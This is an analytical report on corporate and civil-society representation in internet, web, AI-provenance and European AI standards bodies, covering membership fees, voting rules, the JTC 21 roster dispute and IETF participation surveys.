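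Brazil supplied more than 600 attendances, nearly twice as many as Argentina, the next country in Latin America. In-person attendance by Brazilians peaked at 23, at the 2016 meeting in Buenos Aires. Two Brazilian universities also ran remote hubs for that meeting and the ones around it, and both the Internet Society and Brazil's internet steering committee, CGI.br, paid for travel in this period. Silva and colleagues credit the travel grants with much of the rise, but a simple count can't separate the effect of the grants from the effects of the many other changes at the time. Money still matters, since CGI.br funded 18 of the 25 Brazilians at the 124th meeting, in Montreal.

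Remote access has done less for the rest of the region. Most Latin American and Caribbean countries had fewer than five recorded participants in 39 years. According to Silva and colleagues' summary, *In-Person and Remote Participation Review at IETF* (Andrade, Braga and colleagues, 2018) found that remote participation hadn't reduced on-site attendance, so remote access seems to have increased total participation.

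African attendance rose from about 2012 to 2016, for a time exceeding attendance from Latin America and from Oceania, and then declined. Funding or meeting locations may have played a part, since a steady lack of expertise or interest would not explain a rise and fall. According to Zhang and colleagues' slides, Karim Attoumani Mohamed of the Internet Society's Comoros chapter has worked on quantifying the barriers to African participation, a subject on the programme of an IETF-related research group in July 2025.

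Silva and colleagues also used the attendance lists to make a rough split by sector, sorting people by the ending of their email address, such as .com for companies and .edu for universities. Companies had 29.7% of attendances, universities 22.6%, non-profits 2.1% and governments 0.5%, with 44.9% unknown. Without the unknowns, the company share is 54%, almost the same as the 53.3% of respondents in the IETF's 2025 survey who said they worked in business.

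The two sources agree much less about everyone else. Non-profits accounted for under 4% of attendances with a known sector, while 9.2% of survey respondents chose civil society. The sources cover different periods and use different categories. An address ending in .org may belong to the Internet Society or another technical body that doesn't speak for users the way a consumer group does. Companies probably supply about half of the IETF's participants, but nobody has a good count of those who represent consumers, workers or human rights groups.

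### People and votes at W3C

W3C lets anyone join its community groups, which try out ideas. Its chartered groups, the only ones that can produce W3C standards, are limited to members, staff and Invited Experts. Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025) compared the two in *Who shapes Web standards?*, using W3C's records from July 2024. Representatives were more unevenly spread across organisations in the chartered groups, with a Gini coefficient of 0.68, compared with 0.44 in the open groups. In the chartered groups, 20 of the 397 organisations supplied half of all representatives. The researchers estimated that a sample of the same size from the open groups would be this concentrated 1.1% of the time.

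Xavier and colleagues suggest that membership fees may select for larger organisations or for those keenest to influence standards. The fees take a larger share of small budgets. In July 2024, W3C charged €68,000 to companies in high-income countries if they had revenue of €800 million or more, so the fee was less than 0.01% of their revenue. W3C's $7,900 fee for a US non-profit would be 0.4% of the income of a charity that raises $2 million a year. But big companies would send more people to chartered groups even if entry were free, because those groups write the standards. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

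The coefficient also depends on who counts as a possible participant. About 21% of W3C's members had nobody in any group, and the coefficient of 0.68 excludes them. Counting these roughly 80 organisations as having zero representatives in the chartered groups would raise it to about 0.73. Excluding them makes sense in a study of who writes the text, but they are some of the most interesting cases for a study of whether membership leads to participation.

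Google had 693 people in W3C groups, three times as many as Microsoft, which came second. Apart from Invited Experts, the four largest contingents came from browser makers. Companies with more than 250 employees supplied 69% of the members' representatives, and organisations headquartered in the United States supplied 66%.

Large companies had most of the people but not most of the votes among active members, because each member has one vote however many people it sends. Large companies made up 127 of the 303 members with someone in a group, or 42%. Xavier and colleagues used a language model to sort organisations by sector, and it was right for 87% of the 60 they checked. If that rate holds for all 303, about 39 have the wrong label, so the 42% is approximate.

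Google's 693 people share one W3C vote, but their number could still matter because W3C tries to reach consensus before voting. They can read far more drafts than a single delegate from a charity. Xavier and colleagues point out that a company with many representatives can coordinate its work across groups and make support for its position look broader than it is.

Averages for the whole of W3C can also obscure differences between groups. Among organisations in the 38 largest groups, 91% had more than half of their representatives in those groups concentrated in a single topic area. Xavier and colleagues conclude that underrepresented organisations can find groups where they have room to make an impact. This is less encouraging for privacy defaults, because the largest organisations tended to favour the area that combines core browser technology, advertising and privacy, and large companies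 as a sector were especially drawn to a group on web advertising. A charity might find more room in a group on spatial data, but that group does not decide browsers' tracking defaults.

### Seats at C2PA and the Agentic AI Foundation

An organisation's vote at C2PA and the Agentic AI Foundation depends largely on the membership level it pays for. The C2PA figures below come from the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), which contains the coalition's charter as of October 2025. The other figures come from the Agentic AI Foundation's current price list and exclude the separate Linux Foundation dues that paying members owe.

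| Body and level | Annual fee | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA steering | $35,000 | One vote in each working group it joins and one on the steering committee |
| C2PA general | $5,000 | One vote in each working group it joins |
| C2PA contributor | $0 | None when consensus fails |
| Agentic AI Foundation platinum | $350,000 | Guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Agentic AI Foundation gold | $200,000 | May nominate a candidate for a shared, elected board seat |
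| Agentic AI Foundation silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | May nominate people to committees |
| Agentic AI Foundation associate | $0 | None |

C2PA's steering fee was 30% higher than in the July 2025 copy of the charter, while the general fee stayed the same. The newer charter makes it easier for a small organisation to keep its vote, requiring it to attend one meeting or make one contribution in the past three months rather than attend half of the last four meetings. But the Joint Development Foundation's newer text allows only steering members to appeal against the steering committee, and only over procedural errors. The older charter didn't limit who could appeal.

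The steering committee gives final approval to C2PA's specifications. Its six original members, listed in the Joint Development Foundation's older charter, were Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, which makes tools for verifying photographs. C2PA announced in March 2022 that Sony had joined (C2PA, 2022). Google joined in February 2024 and OpenAI in May, by which time the advertising group Publicis was also a member (C2PA, 2024). TikTok moved up from general membership in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026), and by late 2026 Amazon and Meta were on the committee too. The committee had gained companies that run large online platforms and lost two chip designers, Arm, which had become a general member, and Intel, which had become a contributor.

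| Seats | Firms | Media | Public bodies | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA steering committee, 2021 founders | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C2PA steering committee, May 2024 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C2PA steering committee, late 2026 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agentic AI Foundation board seats for members, February 2026 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agentic AI Foundation technical committee, July 2026 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

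The BBC holds C2PA's only media seat, though it could also count as a public body. Sony is in the first column as an electronics company, though it also makes films and music. These classifications affect how votes divide between sectors. When the steering committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs the votes of three quarters of its active members, which is nine if all eleven take part. The nine technology companies on the late-2026 committee, including Sony, could therefore approve a specification even if the BBC and Publicis both opposed it. Technology companies also had exactly enough votes in 2021 (five of six) and May 2024 (seven of nine). Any three members can now block a decision, so the BBC's vote would carry more weight if the technology companies disagreed. C2PA may rarely hold such votes, but members negotiate knowing what would happen if it did.

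The general members are somewhat more varied. Of the 37 on C2PA's list, five are broadcasters, news organisations or publishers, including the Associated Press and Japan's NHK. WITNESS is the only human rights group, and nearly all the rest are companies. Several hundred organisations are contributors, including Agence France-Presse, the *New York Times* and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. Much of the news industry has therefore joined at this level, which is free and carries no vote. These organisations may have decided that a vote wasn't worth $5,000 plus Linux Foundation dues, or that they could make their case without one.

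David Nalley, who chairs the Agentic AI Foundation's board and works for Amazon Web Services, reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that the board filled the technical committee by appointing one representative from each of the foundation's eight platinum members. In July 2026, the foundation listed committee members from Anthropic (which held the chair), Microsoft, Block, OpenAI, Google, Cloudflare, Bloomberg and Amazon Web Services. All eight platinum members are firms and platinum membership is full, so under that rule a university or consumer group could not earn a seat by doing good technical work.

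The committee sets requirements for new projects and reviews project proposals. Each project's maintainers, not the committee, write and control its protocol, so the committee's makeup is only indirect evidence about who chooses the protocol's defaults. Anyone may watch the committee's meetings, and members at every level may join the foundation's working groups. Nalley says platinum and gold members chair those groups. The board's shared gold seat went to Shopify, also a company.

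The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reports that its total membership grew from 146 in February 2026 to 190 in May and 305 in October. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) lists 12 non-voting associates that joined in spring 2026. Six were universities or other educational organisations, and four were public bodies or national laboratories, including the US Army and the government of New South Wales. The other two were non-profits: Consumer Reports and the Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language.

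In September the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that the Gates Foundation was joining as a gold member, so a non-profit can now nominate a candidate for the shared board seat. The list price of that right is $200,000 a year, a tenth of the budget of a charity that raises $2 million. A large philanthropy can afford this and may well speak up for people in poor countries, but its membership is not the same as having those people's own organisations on the board.

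### What a count misses

Consultants are among the hardest participants to classify. If a maker of voice assistants hires an independent expert to argue against deleting recordings, the expert may register under the name of a one-person consultancy. A researcher would then record a small business, and participation would look less concentrated even though the manufacturer had gained influence. Professors whose laboratories depend on a company's grant and charities with corporate donors are hard to classify for the same reason. Funding doesn't prove that someone is following the funder's instructions, but a count that ignores it will usually make a committee look more independent than it is.

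Attendance is also a poor measure of activity. In the IETF's registrations, someone who sits silently through a meeting counts the same as someone who rewrites a draft there. The registrations exclude people who only read the public archives, some of whom may brief colleagues who post. Counting messages avoids the first problem but gives more weight to repetition. Fifty emails about formatting would count for more than one email from an expert on domestic abuse that changes the meaning of "user".

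Employees who disagree with their employers can say so at the IETF. At C2PA the organisation holds the vote, so a sympathetic engineer may be able to improve a draft but cannot vote for it against the company's wishes. Even within one company, people who build privacy features and people who sell advertising may want different things. Xavier and colleagues found that organisations in W3C's advertising groups often also had people in its privacy groups, apparently to improve privacy while preserving data collection. Membership of a privacy group is therefore weak evidence of which default a person prefers.

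Companies also have influence through what they build, which membership lists don't record. TikTok began using C2PA's standard while it was still a general member of the coalition. In July 2026, C2PA reported that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated, using a combination of the standard, invisible watermarks and other tools. The coalition cited this experience when it welcomed TikTok to its steering committee. Similarly, if Google cut its W3C contingent from 693 people to 50, every measure of concentration would fall, but Google would still decide its browser's default behavior.

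## Committee rosters in European and international AI standards

Outsiders can count the IETF's participants because the IETF publishes its archives. JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, publishes neither a member list nor meeting minutes, although its texts can acquire legal force. Public evidence on who takes part comes mainly from a campaign group's LinkedIn search, official descriptions of a questionnaire, and a 14-month Ombudsman inquiry.

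### How a standard acquires legal force

The AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. But the Act doesn't specify how much bias is too much or when a dataset is representative enough. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards that supply this kind of detail.

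In a February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described how these "harmonised" standards work. The Commission assesses each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it then has to show for itself that it complies.

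Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* points out that for most high-risk systems, the company also carries out its own conformity assessment. The committee's wording is therefore likely to determine what the law means in practice. If a standard requires makers of recruitment software to test for bias against disabled applicants but sets no limit on that bias, a maker may comply just by running the test and filing the result. Applicants get only the protection that results, and they cannot change it in the software's settings.

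A draft standard has no legal effect until the Commission publishes a reference to it. Governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

### Who drafts, comments and votes

Experts write JTC 21's drafts in five working groups. National standards bodies appoint most of these experts, but in the working groups the experts speak for themselves and their employers. The national bodies make the committee's strategic decisions and cast the votes.

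| Participant | Drafting | Comments | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| National standards bodies | Appoint experts | Collect national comments | Yes, weighted by country |
| Company, academic and other experts | Yes | In working groups and through their national body | Only by shaping a national position |
| EU-funded consumer, worker, environmental and small-business organisations | Yes | Yes | No |
| European Commission | No, but it advises on the law | Reviews drafts | No, but it decides whether a standard gains legal effect |
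| Anyone in a member country | No | During the Public Enquiry | No |

EU law guarantees representation to four organisations: ANEC for consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards for smaller firms. They cannot vote, because only national bodies can. In principle, each national body has already balanced these interests in its mirror committee, so giving consumers a separate vote would count them twice.

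The mirror committees whose membership is public don't look balanced enough to support that argument. Kroet reports in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* that Corporate Europe Observatory found a corporate share of 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. Civil society made up 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members in the UK, which still takes part in CEN and CENELEC. The Dutch committee had more members from branches of Philips than from civil society organisations.

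A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees, which a national charity can't do. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. This means a Microsoft employee is present while each of those delegations' positions is being decided, but it doesn't give Microsoft three votes, because the head of a delegation has to present the position agreed at home.

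Organisations without a vote can still have considerable influence. Small Business Standards convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and a convenor judges whether the group agrees. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, while ECOS mostly monitors the work. A non-profit can also take part through a national body. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) records that representatives of SaferAI, a non-profit, attended JTC 21's November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen as members of national delegations. About 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for the meeting.

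### A roster of 143 people

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, searched LinkedIn for variations of JTC 21's name to find out who sat on the committee. It added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and a few more from sources such as conference biographies, for a total of 143 names.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
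| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others, with no breakdown | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together had 78 people, or 55%. The group's text doesn't identify the other 29. They may well include staff of standards bodies and public authorities, since neither has its own category.

Nearly a quarter of the company representatives, about 13 people or 9% of the whole roster, worked for US firms. More than half of the company representatives were European, usually one per firm. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each, Amazon had two and Google at least one, together about a tenth of the roster. The count supports the claim that business has a majority much better than the claim that "Big Tech" dominates. The "Big Tech" claim rests on what insiders told the group in interviews.

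The roster is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If the number were exactly 200 and all 143 people were members, the share from companies and consultancies would be between 39% (if none of the missing 57 belonged to that group) and 68% (if all did).

Corporate Europe Observatory's online search for JTC 21 members may have found too many consultants, who sell their expertise and so have more reason than civil servants to advertise a seat on the committee. The group, though, saw no reason to expect such a bias in who mentions JTC 21 online. It couldn't confirm every person's membership, but several of its sources thought the list looked accurate. The result supports the group's long-standing case against corporate lobbying, which is a reason to check its categories carefully.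 Still, the group published its method, and nobody has published a better list.

### Two official answers

In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry supplied most of JTC 21's participants. It called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, and said that civil society had far more experts on the committee than in work on other product safety laws.

A year later, the Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire from JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness and said the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The reply included no response rate or figure for any one category. The results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, where the public can't see them.

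The committee's makeup may have changed in the meantime, or people who care about diversity may have been more likely to respond. The treatment of consultants could also explain the whole difference. On the campaign group's roster, 45% of people come from neither companies nor consultancies. That share would rise to 62% if the 24 consultants described themselves as independents.

The official records don't show who pays the consultants, so they can't settle the matter. According to the Commission, the internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. Even the officials who monitor JTC 21 therefore can't use it to look up an expert's employer or a consultant's clients. Under the code of conduct, participants who use unpublished information from a meeting must also not reveal who else was present or whom those people worked for.

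### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It suggested rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on legislation. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

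The Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with their own rules, and that publishing their working documents would harm their commercial interests. It also argued that the rules for expert groups would exclude the companies that build AI systems, because members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. This is a good reason not to adopt all of those rules, but a poor argument against disclosure, since an engineer can name an employer and stay on the committee.

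CEN and CENELEC said they had done more than usual to inform the public about this work, citing a website, a LinkedIn group, a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and the Public Enquiry on finished drafts. The Commission had earlier suggested that people who wanted to see the documents could join their national body. Joining helps someone who wants to take part, but it would bind a journalist to the same confidentiality rules.

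In an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work. The question of access to agendas, minutes and the committee's composition remained unresolved. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards, but it had not ruled on access to the papers behind them.

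Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several non-binding suggestions. The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim that industry dominates JTC 21.

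### SC 42 and texts from outside Europe

Some of the choices that matter in JTC 21 are made in SC 42, the joint AI committee of the international bodies ISO and IEC, whose texts JTC 21 can adopt as European standards. Under agreements between the European and international bodies, international work takes priority if it meets European legal and market needs. Corporate Europe Observatory counted more than a third of the standards in preparation as highly similar to ISO/IEC texts, using a progress chart that JTC 21's chair published in autumn 2024.

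SC 42's members are national standards bodies from around the world, including the United States, China, Japan, Canada and many European countries. Japan and Canada sent only observers to JTC 21's Copenhagen plenary, so when a text begins in SC 42, non-European countries get a vote that they lack in JTC 21.

There is much less evidence on which sectors take part in SC 42. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a study of ISO standards in general from 2004, before SC 42 existed. The study found that industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. People who took part in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that SC 42 was less diverse.

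The committee's leadership is easier to establish. When the group published its findings, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia were among the working group convenors. JTC 21's chart listed editors for seven of the ISO/IEC standards, and six of those editors were company representatives, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. Editors turn comments into wording, so these positions are probably a better guide to influence than a headcount, although the national bodies still have to approve the text.

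Taking part at the international level also costs more. ETUC reported in November 2025 that none of the contributors to the inclusiveness newsletter could attend SC 42's October plenary in Sydney in person, so they relied on the meeting documents. The four organisations with guaranteed representation in Europe have no automatic place in ISO/IEC committees, so they may not be able to join the debate over an international text until it reaches JTC 21.

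### Whose risk a company has to manage

The definition of "risk" shows how this can affect a protection. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until what remains is "acceptable". The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and it covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations manage AI, defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for the organisation.

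Suppose a recruitment program wrongly rejects 300 disabled applicants a year (all figures here are invented). Its maker expects complaints and lost customers to cost €100,000, while a better version would cost €400,000 to build. Leaving the program alone looks acceptable if "risk" means risk to the maker, but the €300,000 the maker saves does nothing to reduce the risk to applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't tell companies to consider only the risk to themselves. But an expert who worked in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO's definition of risk would have let companies balance profit against human rights inappropriately.

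The dispute was sharpest over quality management, the internal system of checks that Article 17 requires of providers. By the same expert's account, large US technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose. The Microsoft employee who had edited that standard in SC 42 also edited the corresponding work in JTC 21. Opponents objected that the standard covers an organisation's processes, whereas the Act regulates products. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted European law and departing from the rest. The argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

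The Commission then assessed ISO/IEC 42001 itself and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, partly because of "foundational differences" over the concept of risk. On 14 October 2025 the working group unanimously agreed on a separate European draft, which became EN 18286. JTC 21 still proposed adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but assigned the legal role to EN 18286.

A committee in which business probably had a majority declined to rely on a text that some of the largest companies wanted, which counts against the strongest version of the capture argument. But the Commission could refuse to give the standard legal effect, so companies had little to gain by holding out for a text it would reject. The expert also said that nobody had challenged the definition in SC 42 until the AI Act made it an issue. This suggests that the law mattered more than who was on the committee, although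 someone still had to notice the mismatch and argue the point.

The separate standard on risk management, which covers Article 9, is a harder case because "acceptable" has no agreed legal threshold. By late 2025 the working group was dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the draft. It settled those on the definitions and the general requirements for a risk management system, then moved on to the clause on the process companies must follow. JTC 21's working papers are confidential, so the public can't see who made the requests or what wording they proposed. Outsiders can compare the Public Enquiry draft with the final standard, but they can't tell whose arguments led to the draft's wording.

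The group also set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks so it could finish the standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. The catalogue might have named specific harms for companies to look for. Without it, the maker of the recruitment program probably has more freedom to decide which harms to assess.

### What the speed-up changed

By autumn 2025 the standards were badly late. On 30 September the technical board of CEN and CENELEC froze new AI projects that the Commission hadn't asked for. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the exceptional measures that followed in mid-October, aimed at having the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

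Under one measure, JTC 21 was asked to form a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to finish the six most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments. Restricting the group in this way excludes newcomers from the drafting by design and favours organisations that could already afford to be active, though these include ANEC and ETUC as well as large companies.

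The other measure changed what happens to outside comments. Normally, after the Public Enquiry, the committee works through the comments and the national bodies hold a Formal Vote on the final text. Under the new procedure, if the national bodies approve the draft at the Enquiry, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without that vote and leave the comments for the next version. If a disability group first saw the bias standard at the Enquiry, it could find a serious gap and convince everyone of it, and the standard could still take legal effect without a fix.

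CEN and CENELEC said the measures were temporary and the process would remain open, since the working groups would see every draft and anyone could still comment at the Enquiry. Work on the next version would start immediately after publication. Some working group experts raised concerns, and JTC 21's chair drew up an implementation plan in response. The Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. If that is right, a small group of experienced people could be a sensible remedy.

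The measures narrowed the formal opportunities to take part, at least for newcomers and late commenters. We don't know whether they changed who took part, because JTC 21 hasn't published attendance by affiliation from before and after the measures. EN 18286 provides no evidence about the small drafting group either, because the full working group had agreed on the standard's text by the first day of the October board meeting.

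EN 18286 came out in summer 2026, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*. On 19 October, the Commission announced that the standard's reference had appeared in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, so the risk management standard had not yet gained legal effect.

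The deadline that justified the hurry has since moved. In November 2025 the Commission proposed applying the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were available. That would have given companies that disliked the rules a reason to prolong the drafting, at least for a while. The EU Council approved the amendments to the Act in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the final version sets fixed dates instead. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the rules for uses such as recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and that other high-risk rules will follow in August 2028.

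JTC 21 could spend some of the extra time answering Enquiry comments before publication. But in October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to write a European standard from six years to four, while also widening participation for smaller firms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may use "common specifications", a fallback for when standards aren't ready. Under the AI Act the Commission adopts these itself, so it would decide the final wording instead of the committee.

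## Surveys of and interviews with participants

Headcounts can show that few consumer groups sit on JTC 21, but not why. Researchers have therefore asked people directly, through yearly questionnaires at the IETF and interviews there and around JTC 21. Respondents broadly agree on what makes participation difficult. But most of them managed to participate, so their answers don't reliably show how many people these difficulties keep out.

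### The IETF's yearly survey

Since 2021 the IETF has sent a yearly questionnaire to every address on its mailing lists. The first went to 56,000 addresses, according to APNIC's *The results of the first IETF Community Survey* (2021). The response rate was 3.6% that year and 3.7% in 2023, when the IETF used 1,812 responses from 49,005 addresses. The organisers of the 2024 survey wanted more than 2,000 responses "for statistically useful data" (IETF, *FINAL REMINDER*). They got just over 1,400 from about 53,000 addresses, or 2.6% (IETF (2025)). The summary of the 2025 survey gives two totals, 1,480 and "1700+", which imply a rate of 3.0% or 3.4% (IETF (2026)).

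The 2023 report gives a maximum margin of error of ±2.26 percentage points. This matches the standard formula for a 95% margin:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) × √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of responses (1,812), *N* is the number of addresses (49,005), and *p* is the share being estimated, set at 50% to give the widest margin. For a share near 8%, the margin for the whole sample is about ±1.2 points. Regular posters made up 9.49% of respondents, or about 172 people, so the margin for an 8% share of that group is larger, about ±4 points.

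The formula accounts only for random sampling error, but people chose whether to answer. The IETF extrapolated from the 9.49% to an estimate of between 3,500 and 5,750 regular posters, yet by its own count only 4,457 people posted to any list even once in 2025. Activity may have fallen in between, but the likelier explanation is that frequent posters are more willing to answer the survey. If so, the results describe committed participants better than occasional ones.

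The typical respondent in 2023 was between 45 and 54. Respondents were older overall than in 2021, though newcomers were much younger than the rest. About 40% came from Europe, about 40% from North America and 11% from Asia, close to the 2025 shares. Women made up 9.3% of respondents in 2025. The IETF's executive director announced that the gender, employment and sector charts in the 2023 report and in the first version of the 2024 report were wrong (Daley, 2025). The IETF has since replaced them.

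### Testing the rise in women's participation

The IETF reports that women made up 5.42% of regular participants in 2024 and 9.82% in 2025, and calls the rise a meaningful sign of progress. Its summary doesn't give the number of regular participants, but the smallest group that could produce 5.42% is 166 people, nine of them women. The 2025 figure would fit 16 women out of 163. Both totals are about what would be expected if regular participants were still around a tenth of respondents, so the reported rise may amount to seven more women.

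The usual test for a difference between two proportions is

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

where *p* is the share of women in both years combined, here 25 out of 329, or 7.6%. The difference of 4.4 points divided by a standard error of 2.9 points gives *z* = 1.5, short of the 1.96 needed at the 5% level. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 13% of the time. The data fit anything from a fall of one point to a rise of ten.

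Other head counts also fit the published percentages, but the test statistic stays below 1.96 even with 240 regulars in 2024 and 224 in 2025. The rise would have passed the test with about 280 regulars in each survey. The IETF's phrase could also mean the share of women who post regularly, but the rise would still fail the test, since only about 140 to 160 women answered in 2025.

The rise in women's share may still be real. The IETF also found that women were more than twice as likely as men to be first-time participants, and that younger respondents had a more even gender mix. But in its 2023 report, the IETF dismissed an apparent fall in women's share since 2021 as not significant, and a rise should meet the same standard. A few more surveys showing a rise would be much better evidence.

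### What respondents say gets in the way

In 2023 the biggest obstacle overall was the cost of attending meetings, especially for people in Latin America and Asia. In 2024 and 2025 it was the time needed to read emails and documents. Reading time wasn't among the five obstacles listed in the 2023 questionnaire, so the change doesn't show that cost had become less of a problem.

In 2025, new participants gave reading time a score of 2.69 on the survey's five-point scale, where 2 means that something "often" gets in the way and 3 means that it "sometimes" does. Regular participants spent a median of six hours a week on IETF work that year, down from nine in 2024. Six hours is most of a working day, which few charities could spare for one standards body.

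The 2024 survey also suggested that people need 15 to 20 years to feel they understand the IETF's processes well. Learning could be even slower than that, because the estimate comes from comparing newcomers with veterans, and many people who never understood the processes will have left before becoming veterans.

One of the main reasons to think that a skewed committee might be harmless is that engineers may act as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. The survey also asks how often people in working groups do this. The average answer in 2025 was 3.39, between "sometimes" and "often". For the fourth year running, this statement scored lowest of those about working groups. So participants only partly believe that people contribute as individuals, though they gave a higher score (4.10) to the statement that groups decide by rough consensus.

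In 2025 the IETF added an open question to its survey, and 241 people answered it. The IETF drew five themes from the answers, including "corporate capture and loss of individual voice". Former leaders stressed capture, while current leaders mostly wanted operational improvements. Former leaders may feel freer to speak, or they may prefer the IETF as it was when they ran it.

The surveys are least clear about behaviour. The 2023 report concluded that there was a problem but that it was "hard to pin down", while the 2024 report said it was not a major issue. In 2024, women gave lower scores than men for being treated the same as everyone else, having a good opportunity to share their views and feeling part of the community. But they reported no difference in how working groups treated them.

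### Interviews with women at the IETF

The IETF's administrative company commissioned a study of women's experiences of participating in the IETF in 2023. *Experience of Women Participating in the IETF* (Kaeo, 2023) reports on 31 interviews, most of them held in person at that July's meeting in San Francisco. Merike Kaeo, a security consultant who had contributed to the IETF since 1992, recruited interviewees through Systers, the IETF's network for women, and by emailing women who had registered for the meeting. Kaeo also approached women who had recently stopped attending.

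Many interviewees had found their first meeting overwhelming or intimidating. Some had heard beforehand that "the IETF is a contact sport", and some took several years to speak up. None had been shouted at, but many had watched aggressive arguments and feared they would be next. Once they spoke, a few found that their supposedly controversial positions weren't controversial.

Every interviewee whose first impression of the IETF was good credited colleagues who had helped them. Some large companies don't let employees go to the IETF alone, so a newcomer arrives with someone who can explain which drafts matter and back them up on the mailing list. A charity's only delegate has no such colleague. Several interviewees also said that people who worked on policy or for civil society had to defend their positions when they should have been treated as having something to add. This may be the study's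 most useful finding for safety defaults, because they are often the people who know how a setting could harm someone.

Many interviewees said that age, cultural background or experience had shaped their time at the IETF as much as gender had. Many also felt that the culture was slowly improving. Kaeo attributes such views to "many" or "a few" people without giving counts, and deliberately does not analyse them. The study is therefore better evidence of what women can experience at the IETF than of how common those experiences are.

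Interviews also depend on what people notice and are willing to repeat, but an ethnographer can watch them at work. Corinne Cath did this for *Changing Minds and Machines* (2021), her Oxford doctoral thesis on human rights advocacy at the IETF. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) cites the thesis among research showing that technical standards can affect fundamental rights and that people fight over them for political and economic reasons.

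### Interviews around JTC 21

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wanted to know whether civil society could help JTC 21 interpret the AI Act. It searched news articles, websites and LinkedIn for the committee's experts, much as Corporate Europe Observatory later did. Most of the people it identified declined to talk, and most national standards bodies didn't reply. It names seven people it interviewed in spring 2022. Three worked for consumer or trade union organisations, and the others were a professor and experts from Huawei, Ernst & Young and a smaller technology company. JTC 21 had only just started, so some of the experiences they described were from other committees.

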